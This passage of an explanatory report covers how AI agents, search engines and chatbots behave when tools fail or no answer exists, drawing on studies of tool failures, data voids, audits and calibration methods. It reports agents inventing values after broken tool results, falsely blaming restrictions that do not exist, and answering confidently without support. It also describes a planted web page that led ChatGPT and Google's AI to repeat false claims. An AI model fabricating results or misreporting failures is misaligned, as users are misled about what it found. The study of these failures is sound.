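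Scientific databases have similar gaps. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 biomedical resources that agents can use through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. Of these, 52 arose in a resource's own API and 25 in the wrapper, the small program that connects the API to the agent. One search tool returns at most 1,000 records from an archive of more than 61,000. Another returns a success code and an empty list of outcomes for clinical trials whose web pages show "No Results Posted". The agent caused few of the failures, but it got one empty result by searching for "FDAAA 801 violations" when the correct search term was "FDAAA 801". The test cases targeted suspected faults, so 91 out of 198 is not an estimate of how often scientific lookups fail.

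### What the agent tells the user

An empty result is correct if the database has no matching record, but the response looks the same when the request was misunderstood. Li and colleagues tested twelve language models on live services with requests in everyday English. The documentation for one filter gave only one of its 18 accepted terms as an example, and the models chose an unrecognised term in all 88 attempts. When the researchers added the accepted terms to the tool's machine-readable description, the models did this in none of 89 attempts.

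They also followed 94 runs that ended with zero rows through to the final reply. The model tried a different term in only 11 of them, and none of those attempts recovered a result. One model tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was "it", for information technology. In 41% of the 94 runs the reply stated that nothing existed, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. In another 12% the model supplied a figure of its own. One reply put the number of engineers at US companies at 5 to 7 million and did not mention that the service had returned nothing.

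These users asked for counts and lists, where zero is a possible answer. A bank account, by contrast, must have a balance, so an empty or garbled result cannot be the answer to a question about it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 cases of this second kind, set in 16 fictional company systems. In one of them the user asks for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, and the tool returns "#Zx!!" with the status "ok". Sethi and colleagues distinguish four kinds of reply:

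- An honest report withholds the balance and gives the real reason, which is that the account service returned an unreadable value.
- A false excuse also withholds the balance but blames a restriction that does not exist, for example "I am not able to access account balances."
- A hedged answer passes on "#Zx!!" with a warning that it may be corrupted.
- A fabrication presents a value without any warning. The value may be an invented balance, such as $4,182.30, or "#Zx!!" itself.

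They call false excuses and fabrications dishonest because both misinform the user. Their main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, on the 688 cases where the tool's description covered the information the user wanted. The model had instructions to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
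| Garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated value or information | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| Nothing | ok | 8.1% |
| Data that broke off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 0% |

Across all eight types the rate was 14.10%. The two zeros are based on 172 trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 2%, but that is still far below the first four rows. The figure for redacted values is harder to interpret because a reply that the balance is "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication. A person would probably notice the problem, but a program might copy the reply into a report unchecked. Only one of 5,111 replies across the experiments was hedged, so when the model passed on a bad value, it almost never attached a warning.

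False excuses were also rare, at under 2% in every condition. They may be more common where an operator's instructions emphasise privacy. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models empty or damaged results from 12 business tools. With neutral instructions, 1 of 396 replies invented a restriction. When Singh added a sentence about protecting privacy and data security, 15 of 380 did, and nine of those concerned medical records. A user who believes such an excuse will look for permission when the real problem is a broken service. Singh also classed 56.6% of the replies under neutral instructions as fabrications, far more than Sethi and colleagues found, but the definition is very broad. It includes saying that no profile data is available for a given user ID, which is a reasonable reading of an empty list.

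Truncated data comes near the bottom of Sethi and colleagues' table because the cut always fell before the value the user wanted, so the value was obviously missing. A cut that leaves usable data behind is much more dangerous. Kaynar and colleagues, whose agent had reported the sum of half a table as the total, ran four agents through 30 tasks with deliberately broken tools. Of 2,100 such runs, 17.3% ended in fabrication. The rate rose to 38.3% when the tool returned plausible but incomplete data. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least overall (5.5%) but still did so in 27.2% of the runs with incomplete data.

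To check that the content of the result was responsible for the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. Agents mostly accepted the data at once, rather than fabricating after repeated failed attempts had left them short of steps. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Reasoning before acting helped somewhat, since fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the researchers removed that step.

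### Getting the failure into the reply

Telling an agent to be honest works only if the agent has detected the problem. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but for partial data it went from 38% to 40%. They had more success with a second model that monitored the agent, backed by code that checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in any tool output and whether totals matched the retrieved rows. This reduced fabrication to 10.8% overall, but only to 32.1% for partial data. The sum of half a table passes both checks because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

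Sethi and colleagues obtained a larger effect by giving the model a specific way to report failure. Their instruction, a short paragraph, requires every reply to start with the line "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and lists what counts as a failure, including empty, redacted and unreadable values. Dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 cases, 92 improved and one got worse. An instruction to check the tool's output, without a named way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.54%.

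The effect was smaller in software that companies already use to build agents. In CrewAI, whose standard instructions had produced the highest rate of dishonest replies, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. Another program can also read the status line and stop a failed lookup from going any further. Every tool result in this experiment was unusable, so the 0.87% does not show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. That is a real possibility, given that the agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* reported nonexistent problems in more than a quarter of trials.

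Even when an agent sees an error, it may fail to recover if the message suggests a fix it cannot carry out. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five recent OpenAI models that could act only by calling tools. In one set of tasks, the agent's login had expired, and it could recover by calling a login tool with details it had used earlier. When the message gave only the cause, the models recovered in 82% of trials. When the message also said to run a command in a terminal, which the agents did not have, recovery fell to 45%. The recovery rate of GPT-6 Astra, the largest model tested, fell from 75% to 6%, usually because it stopped and left the repair to the user. When the message named the login tool instead of the command, average recovery rose back to 84%.

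When a service rejected calls because it had received too many, agents given the message "Wait before retrying." recovered in 6% of trials, because most ended their turn. Telling them to wait a few seconds and then call a named tool again raised recovery to 88%. A repeated call always succeeded immediately in this experiment, so the gain in practice may be smaller. A useful message names an action the agent can take when the problem is fixable, but has to make clear that stopping is acceptable when the answer is missing.

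### Search results that encourage an answer

A document search rarely gives an agent a reason to stop, because it returns passages whether or not they help. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects whether models decline to answer. They assembled 1,188 questions and had nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, answer them with and without a search tool. Half of the questions were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false assumption, or a necessary detail is missing.

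Search raised the models' average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered their average abstention rate on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 percentage points on average, so the evidence that search generally makes models abstain less is weaker than the averages suggest. When the researchers allowed OpenAI's o4-mini between 0 and 19 rounds of search, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven rounds, while its abstention on unanswerable ones kept declining.

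Xie and colleagues suggest that the cause is that documents mostly record what is known. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or contradicting its premise. The models abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the retrieved documents indicated this, but less than 20% of the time when all of them appeared to support an answer. Part of this difference may come from the questions themselves, since a famous unsolved problem is easy to recognise and many pages describe it as unsolved. Adding ten artificial documents per question that indicated it had no answer raised abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because they ranked too low for the search to return them.

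### A search tool that can report a miss

Chandradevan and colleagues tried a more direct approach, in which the search tool notifies the agent when it finds nothing reliable. They took 257 questions that people had typed into Google and 300 multi-step questions from HotpotQA, and ran each one twice against an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with the complete index and once after software had removed the articles that contained the answer, usually about 30 passages, along with any other passage that mentioned it. The agent could search up to eight times. Because they ran each question both ways, the researchers knew which runs had no answer in the index.

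The seven agents were two sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 model, four Claude models and Search-R1, a small model trained to search. With an ordinary search tool, all of them often gave wrong answers when the evidence was missing. In 65% of these wrong answers, the agent copied a phrase from one of the irrelevant passages.

Three agents, the two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly abstained when the tool reported a miss. The researchers compared five wordings of the miss message without telling the agents about any of them in advance. The table gives average abstention on the unanswerable questions.

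| What the search tool returned | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 24.4% |
| The same passages with a warning of low confidence | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| The code NULL_RESULT alone | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation that the index may lack the information | 83.7% |
| The explanation and a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

With the explanation, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The warning had little effect because the agents still used the passages below it, so withholding doubtful results works better than returning them with a warning. When the tool kept returning passages, a standing instruction to answer "unknown" if no evidence supported an answer raised abstention to only 32.3%.

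These averages combine very different results from individual agents. Qwen3-32B abstained almost every time it received the explanation. Haiku 4.5 did so on 80.3% of the HotpotQA questions but only 34.2% of the Google ones, where it more often answered from memory. Adding the suggestion to answer "unknown" raised its abstention rate on the Google questions to 69.6%. The suggestion also reduced Qwen3-8B's average number of searches on the unanswerable HotpotQA questions from 4.1 with the explanation alone to 1.7.

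These results all assume a perfect detector, because the researchers told the tool which questions had no answer. Chandradevan and colleagues also tried detectors that a real service could use, including statistics of the score list, a cross-encoder and a language model that judged each passage. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the two question sets. The middle columns give the share of questions on which the detector reported a miss at least once.

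| Detector | Misses reported, unanswerable questions | Misses reported, answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Score statistics | 27% | 6% | 26% |
| Cross-encoder, cautious setting | 33% | 5% | 31% |
| Cross-encoder, sensitive setting | 54% | 10% | 45% |
| Language-model judge | 66% | 31% | 55% |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 0% | 94% |

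Abstention rises roughly in line with the share of failures that the detector catches, so a developer whose agent responds to the message can estimate the benefit of a better detector before installing it. The effect of false alarms is harder to predict. The language-model judge raised a false alarm on about a third of the answerable questions, yet Qwen3-8B's accuracy on them fell by only about one percentage point, partly because it already answered most of them wrongly. Haiku 4.5 started with higher accuracy and lost more of it. On HotpotQA, the judge interrupted it on more than half of the answerable questions, and its accuracy fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

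### When the agent answers from memory

The explanatory message had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the most capable agents in the experiment, raising their average abstention rate from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered from what they had learned in training, and were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions and wrong on about 43%. Most of the remaining runs ended without a final answer.

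With the complete index, the two models answered 54% of the questions correctly, so memory alone gave users much of what search could provide. Under the scoring rule from the first section, where a wrong answer loses c points, answering from memory scores better than always abstaining if c is below about 0.9. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers wrong when they were worded differently from the expected answer.

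The standing instruction to answer "unknown" without evidence did not separate good answers from bad ones either. It raised these models' abstention rate to 17.3%, but it removed about ten right answers per hundred questions and only about five wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than roughly 1.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Opus 5.5 on the Google questions, right answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. If mistakes are serious, an operator would do better to block the answer whenever the search fails than to rely on this instruction.

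The 39% also depends heavily on the kind of question. Chandradevan and colleagues used well-known public question sets about Wikipedia facts, which models have probably seen in training. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model gave exactly the expected answer to 36.65% of 3,869 benchmark questions without searching, and attributes this to overlap with the model's training data. Memory helps little with harder research questions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions on which some agents found the key evidence and others did not. Agents were right 73.8% of the time when they found it and 2.2% of the time when they did not. A model has no relevant memory to draw on for a bank balance or a stock level.

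Even on familiar subjects, the user cannot tell whether the agent remembers correctly, and a reply that follows a search looks as if it came from the search. Chandradevan and colleagues recorded whether answers were right, but their results do not show whether the agents disclosed where the answers came from. Disclosure matters a great deal when the answer is about as likely to be wrong as right, because the user then knows to check it. An agent could give the answer it remembers and add that the search found no support for it. This would keep the right answers and make the wrong ones less harmful, though Chandradevan and colleagues did not test it.

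Search-R1, by contrast, abstained in fewer than 1% of the unanswerable runs, even with the explanation. Its training had rewarded only correct answers. It responded to the message by searching more and then answering anyway, wrongly in about 94% of cases. In 72% of these wrong runs, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. In one run, after four consecutive messages that there were no reliable results, it wrote that it had "found out" that the father of Laertes is Polonius, which is true of the characters in *Hamlet* but was not in the search results.

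## How public search engines and chatbots behave when the web holds no answer

In those experiments, researchers removed the answer from the index. On the public web, an answer may be missing because nobody has published it, and anyone with a website can publish something else in its place.

### Data voids

A data void is a search term on which the web has little or no reliable material. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the phrase in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) places these terms between popular ones such as "basketball", which match plenty of good pages, and random strings of letters, which usually return nothing. Only a few pages match a term in between, so those pages come first however poor they are.

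One such term was Harrold-Oklaunion, the name of a Texas town of about 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results, but most of the first page came from weather, property and directory services that generate a page for every town in the country. Golebiewski and boyd judged that anyone could get a new page about the town into the top results fairly easily. Few users would look past the first page, since people opened the second for fewer than 3% of Bing queries.

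Some voids open suddenly. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, also in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Manipulators then used Twitter and Reddit to link the town and the gunman with Antifa, a left-wing movement, and within hours they had influenced the first page of search results. *Newsweek* covered the rumour under the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". The results page cut off the last four words, leaving only the accusation.

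Other voids last for years because only one group uses a phrase. The white supremacist who killed nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 wrote in his manifesto that he had searched Google for "black on white crime" and that the first site he came to was a racist organisation's. News coverage of the manifesto gave search engines better material for that phrase, but white nationalists moved on to a new one. Golebiewski and boyd argue that closing a void requires publishing good material, because new bad pages replace those that are removed.

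### Google's notices about weak results

Google has used three notices to tell users that results are weak. *Getting to great matches in Google Search* (Tucker, 2020) announced the first, which appears when nothing matches the search particularly well and suggests other searches where possible. In June 2021 Google added a second for topics that are changing quickly, with advice to check back later. In August 2022 it added a third for searches where it lacked confidence in the overall quality of the results. The results stay on the page below the notice.

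*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the notices appear. The researchers collected 1.4 million queries from search links that people had posted on social media, and ran them all in three rounds.

| Notice | Introduced | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No great matches | April 2020 | about 1% | about 1% | about 1% |
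| Results changing quickly | June 2021 | 2 queries | 2 queries | 10 queries |
| Not many great results | August 2022 | 0.021% | 0.015% | none |

Ordinary users may see the notices more or less often than this, because people sometimes post such links to steer others towards a conspiracy theory. However, only 0.1% of the queries contained a conspiracy-related keyword.

Robertson and colleagues also rated the quality of the websites in each set of results on a scale from 0 to 1. In October 2023, 0.83% of queries returned results that averaged 0.5 or less. The third notice, which warns about quality, appeared on only 0.45% of those (its recall). Only 17.9% of the pages that carried the notice averaged 0.5 or less (its precision), so it usually appeared on better results. An average is a crude test, because one bad page at the top may do more harm than several lower down.

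The notice was also unstable and easy to avoid. When the researchers repeated 301 queries every few hours, an average of 3.2% of the queries with a notice no longer showed it in the next run. The notice never appeared on a search restricted to a single website, so someone could post a link to a search of one conspiracy site and people who followed it wouldn't see the notice.

The third notice disappeared around August 2024. Google confirmed to Platformer, in *Google gives up on data voids*, that it had turned the notice off. A spokesman said that the notice appeared extremely rarely after ranking improved, and was often wrong when it did appear. The notice's low precision in the study supports the claim that it was often wrong. The claim about ranking is harder to support, because the average quality score rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 during the study, and many queries that had once triggered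 the notice still returned low-quality sites. boyd told Platformer that giving up such a tool "seems like a bad strategy".

Whether a notice helps depends on who reads it. The AI agents in the previous section mostly ignored a warning placed above irrelevant passages, but Robertson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which warnings generally helped people judge low-quality or biased results.

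### From a list of links to one paragraph

A user looking at a list of links can notice that the titles don't fit the question or that the sites look unreliable. A single answer above the list hides much of that evidence. In 2022 Google described a search for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" that had returned the correct date of Lincoln's assassination in a featured snippet, a box that quotes one web page. This seemed to confirm that Snoopy was the killer. Google trained its systems to recognise such false premises and reported showing 40% fewer snippets in these cases.

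AI Overviews, which Google introduced across the United States in May 2024, go further by using a language model to write a new paragraph from the search results, with links. Within weeks, people were sharing the overview for "How many rocks should I eat?" Google (2024) explained that almost nobody had searched for this before and that few pages discussed it seriously. The overview had relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Even a perfect detector of sufficient context could have accepted that article, because it gave an answer of the right kind. Google responded by improving its detection of nonsensical queries, limiting the use of satire and showing overviews for fewer kinds of query.

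In April 2025, users typed invented sayings followed by the word "meaning", and Google's AI Overview explained them even though no page held an answer. According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the overview said "You can't lick a badger twice" meant that you cannot deceive someone a second time. Android Authority tried other invented phrases for *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) and got equally confident explanations. The results page also reported no matches for the exact words, but the overview did not take this into account.

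An overview may invent a definition when it draws on a page that merely shares words with the query. In *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, SAN searched for "milk the thunder meaning", and the overview cited a page about English idioms that did not contain the phrase. The page explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk", so it shared words with the query, like the passage about the Riverside swimming club in the earlier example. A Google spokesperson told The Conversation that overviews, like traditional search, aim to match web content to the words in a query. In a list of links, the user might have seen that the match was poor, but the overview gave a definition, and the user had to open the link to find that the source didn't support it.

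The definitions were often reasonable guesses, and a person hearing the badger saying for the first time might interpret it the same way. But the overview presented its guess as the meaning of an established saying, so a user who wanted to know whether the phrase was real would have got the wrong answer.

Google told Android Authority that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited content available, and sometimes show an overview to provide helpful context. It also said it had made changes to keep overviews from appearing in data voids. Google had announced better detection of nonsensical queries the year before, but this evidently failed to catch the invented sayings.

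PC Gamer's *AI Overview is still 'yes, and'-ing completely made up idioms* found that Google applied the restrictions unevenly. Google withheld the overview when one writer asked about "Never send an AI to do a human's job", but gave a colleague an explanation that cited *The Matrix*. Two searches for "Never cook a processor next to your GPU" produced unrelated meanings, one about badly matched computer parts and the other about repairing a graphics card in an oven.

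In *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, Schwartz (2026) searched for a random string that matched no web pages. Google's AI overview responded well by giving no answer, suggesting that the string might be a typo or random keyboard input, and asking what the user needed. This was an easy case, because random letters are much easier to recognise as meaningless than a made-up saying in ordinary words.

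Generated answers can also make a data void easier to exploit. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how Germain published a web page of false claims about which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs. The page had little competition because, as Gizmodo pointed out in *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, almost nobody had searched for the subject. ChatGPT and Google's AI were soon telling users that Germain was the champion. Golebiewski and boyd had warned of the same weakness in ordinary search, but a search user would at least have seen that the claim came from Germain's own website.

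### How often public products decline to answer

Most audits of chatbots and AI search tools use questions that have answers and count the errors. Those error rates are weak evidence of how a product behaves when no answer exists, but how often it declines to answer is still informative.

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools (CJR, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They picked excerpts for which Google returned the original article within the first three results, so every question had an answer on the web.

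Microsoft's Copilot declined 104 of its 200 queries, according to TechSpot, while ChatGPT declined none. Google's Gemini declined at least 25. xAI's Grok 3 answered 94% of its queries wrongly, so it declined at most 12. The other four tools were Grok 2, DeepSeek and the free and paid versions of Perplexity. Every tool except Copilot was more likely to give a wrong answer than to acknowledge that it could not answer.

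Copilot was cautious, but 66 of the 96 answers it gave were completely wrong. A refusal also does not always mean that a tool has detected a gap in its evidence. Gemini declined some excerpts because they appeared to concern politics. In 2024, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Gemini also often declined questions about the British general election. Those refusals follow a company policy, so counting them overstates how well a tool detects its limits.

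The paid chatbots Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, mainly because they tended to give a definite answer when they could have declined.

Part of the test came closer to asking questions without an answer. Publishers can instruct a company's crawler, the program that collects web pages, to stay away from their sites. The researchers expected each tool to decline questions about articles that its crawler could not read. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) gives the counts for two of them:

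| | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from publishers that blocked the tool | 100 | 70 |
| Fully correct | 0 | 3 |
| Partly answered, without errors | 2 | 4 |
| Wholly or partly wrong | 73 | 63 |
| Declined | 25 | 0 |

These questions could still be answered in principle, because other sites republish or quote news articles. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it, though CJR suspects that Perplexity may have disregarded at least one publisher's instructions. But ChatGPT would have given more than three fully correct answers if it had been able to find copies elsewhere, so its 63 errors are good evidence that it answered without adequate sources. In an earlier CJR test, published in November 2024, ChatGPT gave 153 wholly or partly wrong answers and acknowledged only seven times that it could not answer accurately.

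OpenAI and Microsoft were the only companies to reply, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve citation accuracy and respected publishers' preferences. Microsoft said it honours publishers' instructions to crawlers. Each tool had only one attempt at each excerpt. The companies have since released much stronger models, so these rates should not be taken as current.

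Other large audits also measure errors in general. In a study organised by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, staff from 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news in June and July 2025. The study's toolkit treats an over-confident tone as a separate fault. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. It publishes only results combined across chatbots because it considers the problem industry-wide, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. A change in how often chatbots decline to answer is therefore hard to interpret, since it could come from every product or from just one or two.

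In a more recent audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Fact-checkers then annotated the answers to 22 questions by hand, assessing, among other things, whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limits. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models presented one country's rules as if they applied across the UK. A good reply would have given the rule for each country or asked where the user lived.

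The consumer group Which? asked chatbots about ISAs, which are British tax-free savings accounts, and deliberately gave the annual allowance as £25,000 when the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot answered confidently without correcting the figure, according to TechRound, and a user who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules.

In the other test, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after it published its own articles on them. Reliable material on a new fake is likely to be scarce before publication, so the situation then resembles a data void. Multiple models gave misinformation before the articles appeared, and multiple models still did afterwards. So publishing good material, the remedy Golebiewski and boyd proposed, is not always enough. The chatbot also has to find that material and give it more weight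 than the false claim.

A chatbot can make the opposite mistake and reject a true premise. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT denied the capture, while Perplexity suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly.

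CJR concludes that the cause was the automatic decision about whether to search, and not just old training data. Chatbots often skip searching because it is slow and expensive. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which led the model to use less computation on it. The chatbots could have given users a reason to look elsewhere by saying that they had not searched or that the news might be too recent. Instead, their flat denials led users to have reason to distrust accurate reports.

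## How a language model can tell that it does not know

The chatbots that denied Maduro's capture had not searched, so they could rely only on their training. A model in that position must estimate p, the probability that its answer is right, to decide whether answering is worth the risk. It can estimate p from the probabilities it assigns to its words, its own judgement of its answer, the agreement among repeated answers, or its internal activity.

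### The probability of the answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1. In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single token, so its probability can serve as the model's confidence. For longer answers, researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities.

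A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Answers are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size.

Suppose a model answers 300 questions, 100 at each of three confidence levels, and a wrong answer loses four points (c = 4).

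| Confidence | Right answers | Score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85 of 100 | 85 − 4 × 15 = 25 |
| 85% | 65 of 100 | 65 − 4 × 35 = −75 |
| 60% | 40 of 100 | 40 − 4 × 60 = −200 |

The gaps are 10, 20 and 20 percentage points, so the calibration error is about 17 percentage points. With c = 4, the model should answer only if p is above 0.8. If it uses its raw confidence, it answers the first two groups and loses 50 points overall. If a developer uses these results to correct the scores to 85%, 65% and 40%, the model answers only the first group on similar questions and gains 25 points.

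A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing which questions to answer. This model is right 63% of the time overall, so a score of 63% on every question would be perfectly calibrated. To guide the choice of questions, the score also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which AUROC measures.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models act on their confidence. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions and corrected its confidence by temperature scaling, choosing the temperature τ that minimised calibration error on a separate set of questions. The best τ was 4.1, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme. With two options, this correction turns 99% into about 75%. The corrected confidence had a calibration error of 4.6 points and an AUROC of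 0.90.

The researchers then repeated the questions with an option to abstain and advice that it is better to be "safe than sorry". Right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% and wrong ones from 36.3% to 13.4%. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention much better than question difficulty. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, the correct threshold for c = 3.3. But the change was gradual, and even at 97% confidence it abstained about a quarter of the time. Abstaining removed 34 right answers and 23 wrong ones per hundred questions, so it improved the overall result only for c above about 1.5. Abstaining whenever first-round confidence fell below a fixed threshold would probably have done much better.

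### Asking the model about its own answer

A developer can also ask the model how likely it is to be right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, studied two ways to do this. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that it is true. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the model estimates the probability that it can answer the question, without considering any particular answer.

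"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right. Models also estimated P(True), the probability that an answer they had proposed was correct, and these estimates improved when a model could first look at several of its own answers. Models trained to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question, gave appropriately higher estimates when the prompt contained relevant source material. The P(IK) estimates were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task, so a developer would have to check them again for each use.

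Kumaran and colleagues asked four models to rate their confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did, but they helped predict when each model would abstain, even after controlling for those probabilities.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Token probabilities can mislead when there are many ways to word the same answer because, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains, they mix uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it. For example, a model may put nearly all its probability on Ana Petrov as the founder of the Riverside chess club, but split it between "Ana Petrov founded it" and "The founder was Ana Petrov".

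Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures only the uncertainty about meaning. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each follows from the other. Finally, it calculates how widely the answers spread across the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a version that needs only counting:

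H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the number of answers in group k divided by the total number of answers. For ten answers to the chess club question, using natural logarithms:

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten name Petrov | 0 |
| Nine name Petrov, one names Lind | 0.33 |
| Five name Petrov, three name Lind, two name a third person | 1.03 |
| Each names a different person | 2.30 |

If the system compared exact wording instead of meaning, ten different sentences naming Petrov would also score 2.30. Grouping by meaning can still overstate the uncertainty. "Ana Petrov founded it in 1962" implies "Ana Petrov founded it", but not the reverse, so a strict two-way test puts them in separate groups.

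Farquhar and colleagues designed their method of comparing repeated answers to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are arbitrary and so tend to change from one attempt to the next. It cannot detect a falsehood that the model learned in training and repeats every time. Generating several answers also takes more computation and time than generating one.

### Reading the model's internal activity

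As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. Researchers can train a classifier, often called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model will answer correctly or whether the question is answerable. Most probes compute a weighted sum of the numbers.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* builds its classifiers from the difference between the model's average activity on answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose the activity were just two numbers, averaging (1, 2) for answerable questions and (3, 1) for unanswerable ones. The difference is (2, −1), so the score is twice the first number minus the second. The answerable average scores 0 and the unanswerable average scores 5. A new question with activity (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the classifier would label it unanswerable.

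Such a classifier adds little computation and can make its prediction before the model writes a word, but it does not always add information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run their text through the same layers repeatedly. A classifier applied before the answer appeared did not measurably improve a prediction based on agreement among answers, length, confidence and features of the question, though its result was available sooner.

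### The "can't answer" circuit

Classifiers show that a signal exists but not how the model produces it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced part of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They built a simplified copy of the model out of "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and mapped how the features affected one another. They then tested the map by strengthening or weakening features in the real model.

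One test question asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a person whose name Haiku did not know. When Haiku continued a sentence about him outside a chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". As a chat assistant, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of him.

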